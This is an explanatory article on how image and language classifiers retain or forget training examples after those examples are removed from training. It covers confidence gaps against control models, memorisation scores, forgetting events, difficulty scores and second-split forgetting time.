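# How long neural networks remember training examples after they are removed from training

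## What it means to remember an example that is no longer trained on

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights to correct its errors. Sometimes an example is used for part of training and then removed, while training continues on other examples. The network may stay confident about the removed example long afterwards, or its confidence may fade. Whether it fades, and how fast, matters for privacy because training data can contain personal details. It also matters for requests to delete data from a finished model, and for understanding what a network has learned from its examples.

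Training often continues after an example is last used. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* that developers of very large models often pass over the training data only a few times, or once, so an example from early in the run may not be used again. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains an existing model further on new material), the original data is no longer used.

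### How a network learns from an example

Most of the networks discussed here are classifiers, which assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An example's label is the class given for it in the training data. The network computes one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a case with six classes, in which the scores 0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1 become the probabilities 0.05, 0.09, 0.01, 0.10, 0.74 and 0.01. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, which here is the fifth.

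Training also needs a measure of error, usually cross-entropy loss. For a single example, this is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the labelled class. A probability of 0.70 gives a loss of 0.36, and a probability of 0.30 gives 1.2. The loss is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Stochastic gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of examples and works out, for every weight, how the average loss on the batch would change if that weight rose slightly. These slopes together are the gradient. The algorithm then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the loss:

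$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Developers commonly start with a high learning rate and lower it during training. An epoch is one full pass over the training set. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make an epoch of 20 steps. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, regardless of which examples are in the batch. If that fraction is 1/100,000, a weight that receives no gradient updates falls to about 37 per cent of its original size after 100,000 steps.

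In the gradient formula that Jurafsky and Martin give, an example's effect on the weights for its labelled class is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network assigns to that class. This factor is 0.02 when the probability is 0.98, and 0.98 when the probability is 0.02. Examples that the network already gets right therefore barely change these weights, while an example that contradicts the rest of the data changes them a great deal. Removing an example from training ends its effect on the gradient in later steps but does not reverse the steps already taken.

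A language model is also, in effect, a classifier. Its classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words, and its labels come from the text itself. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Large Language Models*, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at each position is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next.

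### Confidence and the confidence gap

A network's confidence on an example is the probability it assigns to the example's training label, even if that label is wrong. For a photograph of a cat labeled "dog", the confidence is the probability the network assigns to "dog".

A network may be highly confident on a removed example because it still carries a trace of that example, or because it learned enough from other examples to get this one right anyway. Telling these apart requires a control model, which is trained the same way but never on the example in question. The confidence gap is the first model's confidence on the example minus the control model's. It measures the part of the confidence that is due to having trained on the example.

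Take three invented photographs. One shows a typical cat, one a cat of a rare breed, and one a cat with the wrong label, "dog". A network trains on all three for a time and then continues without them. Some while later, the confidences are these:

| Removed image | Confidence | Control model's confidence | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cat | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Cat of a rare breed | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
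| Cat with the label "dog" | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

Judged by the gap between its confidence and the control model's, the network remembers the mislabelled image best and the typical cat least, the reverse of what its confidence alone would suggest. The control model reaches 0.97 on the typical cat from other photographs of cats, so the network's 0.98 is no evidence that it remembers this particular image. Ordinary cats help somewhat with the rare breed, but most of the network's confidence on it comes from the image itself. Nothing else in the data supports labelling the last animal a dog, so almost all of the network's 0.90 confidence in that label comes from remembering the image.

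A network has completely forgotten an example when its confidence on that example returns to the control model's, whether that is high or low. For the typical cat, this is a drop from 0.98 to 0.97, too small to notice, while for the mislabelled cat it is a drop to 0.02. A network could therefore forget all three images completely and still appear to remember the typical cat on a test that only checks whether its answers are right.

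Real training sets contain the same spread. *Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management* (2025) took 30,000 training examples and averaged the confidence of 128 models that had not trained on them. It classed 27.5 per cent of the examples as easy to generalise to, 20.8 per cent as hard, and the rest as in between. The cutoffs are partly a matter of choice, but for a large share of ordinary data, we should expect high confidence on a removed example whether or not the model retains anything of it. Designers of membership inference tests, which try to tell from a model's outputs whether a given example was in its training data, ran into the same difficulty. Jagielski and colleagues note that many examples have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them, and that some keep a high loss even when it did. The best tests therefore set a separate threshold for each example, using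 models that trained with it and models that trained without it.

Comparing a model with a single control can also mislead, because two training runs usually differ in their random starting weights and data order, so the result may partly reflect chance. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging over many control models or by making the two runs as alike as possible. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, using OLMo 2 1B, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of its training from the same starting point and with the same data order, but replaced about 0.2 per cent of the chunks of text with documents they had chosen. The institute's original run served as the control. For each document they computed a "gain", the average log probability per token in the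 new run minus that in the original, which is a confidence gap on a logarithmic scale.

Even with so close a control, the raw difference did not measure memory alone. Scientific papers that Banaei and colleagues never inserted gained 0.0421 nats per token (a nat is the unit of the natural logarithm), while inclusion itself added only 0.0232 for the papers they did insert. Training on some papers had evidently made the model better at papers in general. To correct for this, they paired similar documents, inserted one from each pair at random, and subtracted the gain of the one they held out. Similarly, for images, a confidence gap between two models isolates the effect of a single example only if the models differ in that example alone. When a whole group of examples is removed together, part of the gap on each may come from removing the others.

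### The memorisation score

A closely related quantity comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, who introduced it as part of a theory of why memorising rare examples can help a network on new data. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and the example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

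where $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without that example and $h$ is the model that comes out of a training run. The probabilities range over the randomness of training. Suppose that 95 of every 100 networks with the rare breed in their training set label it correctly, and that only 30 of every 100 do so without it. Its score is then 0.65. Feldman suggests treating a label as memorised when the score exceeds some fixed value such as 0.5. A score near zero can mean that the example is easy, but also that the network fails on it either way.

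The score counts right and wrong answers across many runs, so a network that gives the label a probability of 0.60 normally counts the same as one that gives it 0.99. The confidence gap keeps that difference. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents Feldman's definition alongside a more general one, counterfactual memorisation, which allows any measure of performance. If the measure is the probability of the training label, the result is the average confidence gap between models trained with the example and models trained without it.

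Computing the score directly, by leaving out one example at a time, is impractical for any large dataset. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that even rough scores for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, so that every example was present for many models and absent for many others. The images with high scores were a mixture of atypical images and outliers or mislabelled ones, much like the last two rows of the table.

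### Three meanings of "removed"

Researchers use "removed" for three different operations. In Feldman's formula, removing an example means taking it out of the dataset and training a new network from scratch. The new network never trained on the example, so it has nothing to forget and serves as a control model.

Retention concerns a network that trains on an example and then continues training without it. Jagielski and colleagues compared a model that trained on some extra examples for a time with one that never did, after both had continued training on the same remaining data. A removed example has already changed the weights, and only further training on other data can weaken its effect.

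In unlearning, someone asks for their data to be deleted from a finished model, and the developer changes the model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on those examples. Jagielski and colleagues stress that unlearning is intentional, whereas forgetting may happen without any intervention. They also hold unlearning to a stricter standard, under which no attack on the deleted example may succeed, while their definition of forgetting tolerates a small success rate.

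Confusing these operations leads to bad inferences. A memorisation score of 0.65 for the rare breed means that leaving the image out from the start would have changed the prediction in most runs. It does not show how long the network stays confident after the image is removed partway through a run. Confidence might stay at 0.95 for a hundred epochs or fall to 0.30 within one. The score indicates how much confidence there is to lose, but the speed of the loss has to be measured in a separate experiment.

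### Lasting traces or later updates

Jagielski and colleagues describe two competing hypotheses. The first is that memorisation is the stronger effect, so traces of early examples stay detectable long after the network last trained on them, perhaps because those examples strongly influenced the early steps of optimisation. The confidence gap would then level off above zero. The second is that forgetting is stronger, and the many later updates to the weights erase those traces, which would shrink the gap towards zero. Different examples in the same network could behave differently.

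Theory alone does not settle whether a trace of a dropped example survives. For a simple model such as logistic regression, the loss is convex, so it has at most one minimum, and gradient descent can find it from any starting point (Jurafsky and Martin). If such a model trains all the way to the minimum for the remaining data, it ends up exactly where a control model would, and no trace of the dropped example can survive. Networks with several layers have no such guarantee. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) reviews evidence that updating on the same two batches in a different order can lead to different weights, and that runs from the same starting weights can settle into solutions that behave differently. An early example might therefore move a network into a region that it never leaves. This makes a lasting trace possible, but it does not show that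 one photograph among a million leaves a detectable one, because two networks can differ in many ways and still give that photograph the same probability.

Catastrophic forgetting, the older and better-known use of the word, is different from what either hypothesis describes. It happens when a network learns several tasks in sequence and its performance on the earlier ones drops sharply as it learns a new one. For example, a network that has learned to tell animals apart becomes bad at it after training on vehicles. With removed examples, the task stays the same and only particular examples disappear. Jagielski and colleagues observe that either kind of forgetting can happen without the other. A network that has become bad at animals may still lean towards "dog" for the one mislabelled cat, which is a detectable trace of that example. Another may remain excellent at animals because it generalises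 well, yet keep no trace of any individual photograph.

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, asked whether something like catastrophic forgetting also happens within a single task. They counted forgetting events, in which the network misclassifies a training example it had previously classified correctly. Their basic measure applies to examples that are still in the training set, so the network will train on a forgotten example again.

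## Forgetting events and example difficulty during ordinary training

Toneva and colleagues treated each batch in stochastic gradient descent as a miniature task, and asked whether the updates for one batch undo what the network learned from earlier ones. Checking every example after every update would be too slow, so their procedure checks an example only when it comes up in a batch, just before the weights are updated on that batch. If the network now misclassifies an example it got right at the previous check, the example's count of forgetting events goes up by one. This count is a lower bound, because the network can forget an example and relearn it between two checks.

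Because the check comes before the update, it tests whether the network still gets an example right about one epoch after last training on it. An example with no forgetting events has passed every check since the network first got it right. The procedure never tests a much longer gap, because the network trains on the example again right after each check.

Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the network learns it at some point and never gets it wrong afterwards. Examples that the network never gets right can't be forgotten either, so their forgetting count is zero, the same as for the easiest examples. *Less Is More in the Long Tail* (2026), which uses forgetting counts to order the training examples for image segmentation, notes the same problem. Toneva and colleagues solve it by ranking such examples as if the network had forgotten them infinitely often.

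### Which images networks forget

The share of unforgettable images varies widely between datasets. The table lists this share for four standard datasets of small images. It also lists the share of images that Toneva and colleagues could remove, starting with the least forgotten, without lowering the test accuracy of a newly trained network.

| Dataset | Contents | Unforgettable | Can be left out |
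|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 91.7% | 80% |
| Permuted MNIST | The same digits with their pixels rearranged in one fixed way | 75.3% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs in 10 classes | 31.3% | 30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs in 100 classes | 7.62% | About 8% |

For the first three datasets, the unforgettable share includes only images that the network never forgot in any of five training runs. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class as CIFAR-10, so the network has fewer similar images to help it learn each one. Some CIFAR-100 images, including the 36 most forgotten, appear more than once under different labels, such as a photograph labelled both "girl" and "baby". A network cannot give both answers, so learning one copy makes it more likely to get the other wrong.

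Networks also tend to forget images that people would find odd. The unforgettable CIFAR-10 images show obvious cases, such as a plane in a clear sky, while the most forgotten ones are ambiguous or unusual. When Toneva and colleagues randomly changed 20 per cent of the labels, the most forgotten images were mislabelled, and none of the mislabelled images was unforgettable. The same images had far fewer forgetting events with their original labels.

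The counts are fairly stable. On CIFAR-10, the average correlation between two runs with different random seeds was 0.89, and the correlation between totals over two groups of five runs was 0.98. Largely the same images were unforgettable for a small convolutional network and for ResNet18, which is much deeper. Toneva and colleagues estimated how much forgetting would happen by chance by shuffling the gradients of a real run and applying them to a copy of the network. The copy forgot no image more than twice. This is a weak baseline because a network with shuffled updates learns little, so it classifies few images correctly in the first place. The correlation between seeds is better evidence that the counts reflect something about the images.

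Freese and Theunissen (2026), in *Data Pruning*, repeated the pruning result and could discard about 40 per cent of their CIFAR-10 training images and 90 per cent of their MNIST images with little loss of accuracy. But at those levels, choosing images by score beat choosing at random by only about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and by less on MNIST. With heavy label noise, pruning by forgetting count failed badly because it removed the mislabelled images last. Pruning also removes images before training starts, so it cannot show how quickly a network would forget them.

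### Training on two halves in turn

Toneva and colleagues ran one experiment in which they temporarily removed some examples from training. They split 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images into two halves and trained a network on one half at a time, switching every 20 epochs, while tracking its accuracy on both. Accuracy on the half not in use fell somewhat, even though both halves were random samples of the same data.

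They then put unforgettable images in one half and forgettable images, those with at least one forgetting event, in the other. While the network trained on the unforgettable half, its accuracy on the forgettable half dropped more sharply than in the random split. The network lost very little accuracy on the unforgettable images while it trained only on the forgettable ones.

Toneva and colleagues suggest that the forgettable images "support" the unforgettable ones. If so, the network may have kept classifying a photo of a typical cat correctly because it was still training on difficult cats, not because it kept any trace of that photo. Testing this would require a control model trained only on the forgettable half. If it did equally well on the unforgettable images, there would be no confidence gap to explain. The drop on the forgettable half is easier to interpret, because it means that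 training on those images had given the network some accuracy that training on the other half could not sustain. But the idle periods lasted only 20 epochs, and average accuracy over 5,000 images does not show whether any individual image left a lasting trace.

A network can also start misclassifying an example without having lost a memory of it. In *Relearning Forgotten Knowledge*, Stern and Weinshall (2024) measured the share of held-out images that a network classified correctly at some epoch but incorrectly at the end of training. Every network they tested, on three image datasets, had some such images, even when overall test accuracy never fell. The share was larger for bigger networks and when there was little training data. The networks had never trained on these images, so they had no memory of them to lose and must have become worse at some kinds of image while improving on others.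 Presumably some forgetting events in training examples have the same cause. A control model could then start misclassifying such an example too, in which case the network's confidence would fall while the confidence gap stayed much the same.

### Other measures of difficulty

Researchers have proposed many other ways to score how hard an example is. The one closest to a control model is the consistency score of Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*. It is the probability that a network gets an example right after training on a random set of $n$ other examples:

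$$C_n(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\Pr(\hat{y}=y \mid D, x)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the random training set, which excludes the example, and $\hat{y}$ is the network's prediction. This is nearly the second term in Feldman's memorisation score, the probability that the network predicts the example's label when the example is left out of training. For CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10 to 90 per cent of the data, and averaged the results. A low score means that training on other examples does not lead the network to predict this label, but the label may be wrong or the example may be rare. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, removing the lowest-scoring images improved test accuracy at first, because many were mislabelled. After about 10,000 removals, accuracy fell because rare but correctly labelled images were also being removed.

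Learning time is the point in training after which the network's prediction for an example no longer changes. It depends partly on the learning rate. Jiang and colleagues found that under ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the images with the lowest consistency scores are barely learned at all while the rate is high. With Adam, a method that adapts the learning rate as it goes, the easy and hard images were much closer together. A late learning time can therefore mean that an example is difficult, or only that the rate had not yet come down. Nor is it a good substitute for a forgetting count. Toneva and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.56 between how late a network first gets an example right and how often it forgets it. (A rank correlation compares two orderings; 1 means that they are identical and 0 that they are unrelated.)

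Swayamdipta and colleagues, in *Dataset Cartography* (2020), plot each example by the network's average confidence over all epochs and by how much that confidence varies between epochs. Easy examples have high, steady confidence, hard ones have low, steady confidence, and ambiguous ones have confidence that varies strongly. Neither measure depends on the order of the epochs, so an example whose confidence rises from 0 to 1 halfway through training gets the same values as one whose confidence falls from 1 to 0 at that point. The network has learned the first example and forgotten the second. A mislabelled example and a correctly labelled but very difficult one can also have the same position on the plot.

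Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, wanted a score that was available after a few epochs. One version is the average size of an example's gradient. The other, usually called EL2N, is the average size of the network's error:

$$\text{EL2N}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x) - y \rVert_2$$

where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities, $y$ is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere, and the average is over training runs. With two classes, a confidence of 0.9 gives an error of 0.14 and a confidence of 0.1 gives 1.27. After ranking CIFAR-10 by this score, Paul and colleagues could discard the lower half without losing accuracy. They had first reported that gradient size worked even before any training, but they withdrew this after Kirsch, in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023), traced the result to a software bug.

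An error score measured early in training can be high both for examples that teach the network a lot and for examples that are mislabeled. Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a few of the highest-scoring images improved accuracy, especially when they had corrupted some labels. An example with a small gradient has little effect on the others at that step, but one with a large gradient can also have little effect, because gradients from different examples can cancel out.

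*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures an example's difficulty by its prediction depth in a trained network. After each layer, the example is classified by a vote among the 30 training examples whose internal representations are most similar to it. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always agrees with the network's final answer. Harder examples have greater prediction depth. The measure ignores whether the final answer is right, so a misclassified example can also have a low depth.

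Baldock and colleagues avoid part of the problem by measuring depth twice, once when the example is in the training set and once when it is held out. For the mislabelled cat from the earlier table, the network's prediction would probably settle early on "cat" when the image is held out, but late on "dog" when the network has trained on it. For an image from a rare subgroup, such as a rare breed, the prediction tends to settle late in both cases. Other images are ambiguous only until the network has trained on them with their label, so their predictions settle late when held out but early in training. A score that uses only training examples would tend to group the mislabelled cat with the rare breed, because the predictions for both settle late in training.

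### How far to trust a score

Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared a range of these scores on CIFAR-10, using 40 training runs of the same network. About 85 per cent of the variation across the scores lay along a single dimension, which they interpret as a shared notion of difficulty. The ranks of individual images were much less dependable. When scores were averaged over five runs, the typical image's rank differed between two such averages by 3 to 10 per cent of the length of the ranking, depending on the score. If a researcher used five runs to split the dataset into easy and hard halves, repeating the process would move 5 to 20 per cent of the images to the other half. Hard images varied the most from run to run.

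This is compatible with the high correlations that Toneva and colleagues report. When a dataset has a large group of easy images and a smaller group of hard ones, the correlation between runs can stay high even if many images change rank within their group. Retention studies can reasonably compare the most forgotten tenth of a dataset with the least forgotten tenth. It is much riskier to conclude from one run that a particular image is hard to retain.

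Difficulty scores also depend on the type of network. Jiang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 between the consistency scores of several convolutional networks, the standard design for images at the time. But for most types of score, Kwok and colleagues could perfectly distinguish two such designs using the scores of eight carefully chosen images.

All the scores that Kwok and colleagues computed themselves came from images in the training set. Scores of this kind still indicate fairly well what a network would do without the image. Jiang and colleagues averaged a network's confidence on each training image over the course of training, and the result had a rank correlation of about 0.9 with the consistency score. Forgetting counts did slightly worse and needed more epochs. A low forgetting count is therefore poor evidence of a strong memory, because more often than not the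 network would have classified the image correctly without training on it.

### Forgetting curves for single images

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that his memory of lists of nonsense syllables dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. Some researchers have used similar curves to decide when a network should next train on an example. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) tested whether such a curve describes how a network forgets individual images.

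They fine-tuned two networks that already had general training on photographs: ResNet-18, which is convolutional, and DeiT-Small, a transformer, which relates all parts of an image to one another. One dataset, OCTDL, has 2,064 retinal scans in seven very unequal classes. The other, CUB-200, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For five epochs they trained only a new final layer, and then the whole network for up to 45 more. After every epoch they recorded whether the network classified each training image correctly, which gave each image a sequence of rights and wrongs. To each sequence they fitted an exponential curve,

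$$P(\text{still correct after } t \text{ epochs}) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

where $t$ counts from the epoch in which the network first got the image right. A larger decay constant $\lambda$ means faster forgetting. With $\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, the chance of a correct answer would be 37 per cent after ten epochs.

Some images were more fragile than others in run after run. Over ten seeds with the same training set, the rank correlation of decay constants between two runs of the same network was 0.37 to 0.59. An earlier version of the study found almost no agreement because it matched images by their position in the training data, which changed from run to run. The correlation between two different networks was lower, at 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. The transformer trained for fewer epochs, so Daga and Ramu cut all runs to the same length, and the difference remained. The transformer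 also used a smaller batch size on the birds, which they could not rule out as a cause.

The number of images in a class did not predict forgetting. The networks forgot the smallest class of scans, which had 19 training images, the least. The bird species they forgot most, such as the California gull, have close lookalikes in the dataset, though Daga and Ramu did not test whether this resemblance explains the forgetting. The loss after the first five epochs was a better predictor. Its rank correlation with the decay constant from a different run was 0.29 to 0.43.

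The steadily falling curve failed to describe how the networks forgot images. It can represent only images that are forgotten and never relearned, and these made up just 0.1 to 0.8 per cent of the images. Depending on the network and dataset, 55 to 77 per cent were never forgotten after the network first classified them correctly. Nearly all the others were forgotten and then relearned, most of them only once.

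Among images with at least one forgetting event, the curve predicted the sequence slightly worse than the image's own average would. A power law, which falls more slowly later on, and an exponential that levels off above zero did little better. Daga and Ramu conclude that the assumption of steady decline causes the poor fit, whatever the exact formula. Counting every image that was never forgotten as a perfect fit hides the poor fit, because the curve then appears to explain 52 to 77 per cent of the variation.

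They found that two probabilities described these images better. In each epoch, the network had a 2 to 5 per cent chance of misclassifying an image it had previously classified correctly, and a 47 to 70 per cent chance of correctly classifying one it had previously got wrong. An error therefore lasted about one and a half to two epochs on average.

Human-style forgetting curves may still describe groups of examples. Daga and Ramu cite an experiment by Kline, who withheld one digit class from a network trained on MNIST. Recall of the class as a whole declined along a power law and recovered when the digits returned. Average recall over many images can fall smoothly even if each image alternates between being recalled and forgotten. Kline also removed the class from training, whereas the scans and birds stayed in the training set.

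Daga and Ramu tried to improve training by using the decay constants to show the network fragile images more often. Their sampler gave higher priority to images with larger decay constants and to those that had not appeared recently. In the strongest setting, the highest-priority image was 28 times as likely to be chosen as the lowest-priority one. They also tried showing easy images first and hard images first. None of these schedules beat uniform sampling, and none of the 48 comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With three runs per schedule, the experiment could detect only accuracy differences of about four percentage points or more, so a small benefit remains possible. There may have been little to gain because the networks usually relearned a forgotten image within an epoch or two anyway.

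The recoveries also show why none of these records can be used to determine how long a network remembers an example without further training on it. Suppose that in each epoch a network has a 5 per cent chance of forgetting an image it knows and a 50 per cent chance of relearning it once forgotten. Over a long run, the network will be right about the image 91 per cent of the time. If training then continues without the image, the outcome depends on what caused the recoveries. If they came from training on the image itself, they stop, and at the same rate of forgetting, the chance that the network is still right after 50 epochs is only 8 per cent. If they came from training on similar images, they continue, and the network is still right 91 per cent of the time. The rate of forgetting could also change once the image has been absent for longer than an epoch. All of these possibilities fit the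 same record from ordinary training, so distinguishing them requires removing the image and continuing to train, as researchers do when they measure second-split forgetting time.

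## Which examples a classifier forgets once they are removed

Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment on several image datasets and one text dataset in *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*. They split each training set at random into two equal halves, A and B, and trained a network on A until it classified every example there correctly. They then removed A, continued training the same network on B alone, and checked after each epoch which examples in A it still classified correctly.

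Most of the experiments used ResNet-9, a small convolutional network. Both phases used the same settings, including a learning rate that rose to 0.1 by the tenth epoch and then fell. A phase lasted at most 100 epochs and ended early once the network had spent five epochs at 100 per cent accuracy on its current half.

Each example in A gets two numbers. Its first-split learning time is the epoch of training on A from which the network always classifies it correctly:

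$$\text{fslt}_i = \min\{\,t^* : \hat{y}^{\,t}_{i,\,A} = y_i \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}$$

Its second-split forgetting time is the epoch of training on B from which the network never classifies it correctly again:

$$\text{ssft}_i = \min\{\,t^* : \hat{y}^{\,t}_{i,\,A\to B} \ne y_i \ \text{ for all } t \ge t^*\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the example's label and $\hat{y}^{\,t}$ is the network's prediction after $t$ epochs of the phase in question. If, during training on B, the network gets an image right through epoch 4, wrong at epoch 5, right at epoch 6 and wrong from epoch 7 to the end, the image's forgetting time is 7. An image that the network gets right at the last epoch has no forgetting time, however often the network got it wrong before. An image that the network gets wrong only at the last epoch counts as forgotten, although the network might have got it right again after another epoch.

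### Mislabelled, complex and rare examples

An example can be hard because its label is wrong, its whole category is difficult, or few other examples resemble it. Maini and colleagues built a separate test for each case.

To test wrong labels, the researchers gave incorrect labels to a random 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images in each half. During training on A, the network learned many of the mislabelled images at the same time as correctly labelled ones, so learning time did not separate the two groups well. Forgetting time did, because once training moved to B, the network soon stopped giving the mislabelled images their wrong labels but never forgot a large share of the others. We should expect this, since a removed image of a cat labelled "dog" conflicts with more than 2,000 cats in B labelled "cat".

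To study difficult categories, Maini and colleagues mixed handwritten digits from MNIST with photographs from CIFAR-10. The network had four classes, each combining one digit with one kind of photograph, so that a handwritten 0 and an aeroplane had the same label. They call the photographs complex examples because they are much harder to classify than digits. They again corrupted 10 per cent of the labels. The network learned many correctly labelled photographs as slowly as mislabelled images. During training on B, it quickly forgot the mislabelled images but remembered the correctly labelled photographs about as well as the digits.

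The evidence on rare examples is weaker. Maini and colleagues say that networks forget them slowly, but their evidence comes mainly from artificial data. Each example was a long list of random numbers, and each group of examples had raised values at a few positions of its own. These values were raised by 5 for typical groups and by 4 for complex ones, which made the complex groups harder to detect against the noise. Rare groups had only a handful of members in A and B together. While training on B, the network forgot the mislabelled examples quickly and the rare ones slowly, and it never forgot the complex ones. Their mathematical analysis of a linear model predicts the same order.

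Maini and colleagues found no such slow decline on real photographs. They used CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes are grouped into 20 broader ones (maples, oaks, palms, pines and willows are all trees), and trained the network to name only the broad class. Within each broad class, they kept 500 images of one subclass, 250 of another, and 125, 64 and 32 of the other three. An earlier experiment, which grouped photographs by how much of the object was visible, had shown no strong link between rarity and learning time, perhaps because some rare views were easy. They therefore averaged the new results over 20 random versions of the dataset, changing which subclasses were rare and which images they kept. The network learned images from small subclasses later, but the size of the subclass was only very weakly related to when it forgot them.

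The network therefore kept classifying removed images from the small subclasses correctly for about as long as the rest, but it may not have remembered them individually. After the division into halves, B still held about 16 images of the smallest subclass, along with hundreds of other trees, and a network could learn from those to call a removed willow a tree. Second-split forgetting time involves no control model, so it cannot distinguish this from lasting memory of the willow itself. A control model trained only on B would distinguish the two. It would probably classify many of the complex photographs correctly too, since B contains thousands of similar ones.

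Networks do not always forget wrong labels quickly either. When Maini and colleagues moved the mislabelled examples in the artificial data from typical groups to rare ones, the network forgot them about as slowly as it forgot correctly labelled rare examples. B contained almost no examples from those groups from which the network could learn the right label. The network should therefore forget the label "dog" on a picture of a cat sooner if the cat is an ordinary tabby than if it belongs to a breed that hardly appears elsewhere in the data.

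Networks also forget some correctly labelled images early. In a network trained to tell CIFAR-10's horses from its aeroplanes, the first images forgotten included aeroplanes against green backgrounds and horses against blue ones. The network had apparently learned to rely on the background, and the images in B, where most aeroplanes presumably appear against the sky, strengthened that reliance. Early forgetting is a sign that an example conflicts with what the network learns from the remaining data, and a wrong label is only one possible cause of that conflict.

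### Using forgetting time to find wrong labels

Maini and colleagues tested how well different scores pick out mislabelled images. They report the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen mislabelled image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correctly labelled one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows four of their five datasets. Imagenette is a set of ordinary photographs in ten classes.

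| Score | Imagenette | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-split learning time | 0.834 | 0.740 | 0.973 | 0.700 |
| Share of epochs on A with a correct answer | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.899 |
| Confidence added up over training on A | 0.786 | 0.947 | 0.965 | 0.860 |
| Number of forgetting events | 0.781 | 0.580 | 0.377 | 0.300 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.997 | 0.865 |
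| Share of epochs on B with a correct answer | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.998 | 0.885 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.926 |

In Maini and colleagues' results, confidence during training on A does slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10, and the share of correct answers on A does better on CIFAR-100. Their claim that forgetting time beats the existing scores on every dataset therefore does not hold in their results. A stronger argument for measuring forgetting is that combining learning and forgetting times (last row) gives the best result on the first, second and fourth datasets and ties for the best on MNIST, so the second phase of training adds information that the first lacks. They also found that when the data contained wrong labels, leaving out the earliest-forgotten images made a new network more accurate.

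Forgetting events identify mislabelled images poorly here. On MNIST and CIFAR-100 their AUC is below 0.5, which means that mislabelled images tended to have fewer forgetting events than correctly labelled ones. Toneva and colleagues, by contrast, had found mislabelled images among the most forgotten. The AUC is probably low because a network often learns a mislabelled image very late and has little time left to forget it, as Maini and colleagues also suggest. Their runs stopped soon after the network had learned everything, which would have left even less time.

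Maini and colleagues found a similar pattern in text. They took BERT, a language model already trained on general text, and fine-tuned it on one half of SST-2 and then on the other. SST-2 is a set of sentences from film reviews, labelled "positive" or "negative". They list ten sentences that the model had forgotten by the third epoch on the second half, and all ten have the wrong label. For example, "Lacks depth" is labelled positive. Because these ten sentences come from one end of the ranking, they show that early forgetting can point to wrong labels in text, but not how many mislabelled sentences the model kept.

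### How the training settings change the result

Forgetting times are fairly repeatable when the settings stay the same. Between runs with different random seeds, their correlation was 0.81, compared with 0.52 for learning times. Between different network designs it was 0.63, though it rose to 0.85 among the images that the networks forgot earliest. These are probably the images that conflict most with the rest of the data, which would affect any network. Changing the optimiser affected forgetting times less than learning times, and even with Adam, the network forgot the mislabelled images sooner.

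The learning rate matters far more. Maini and colleagues point out that if it is very small during the second phase, a large network can learn all of B without forgetting A. The weights need to move only a short distance to fit the new examples. In their tests on CIFAR-10, nearly all examples had indistinguishable forgetting times at a very low rate, whichever network or schedule they used. A very high rate can make training unstable and cause the network to forget A wholesale. Forgetting time is informative only between these extremes, and Maini and colleagues recommend a rate similar to the one used in the first phase.

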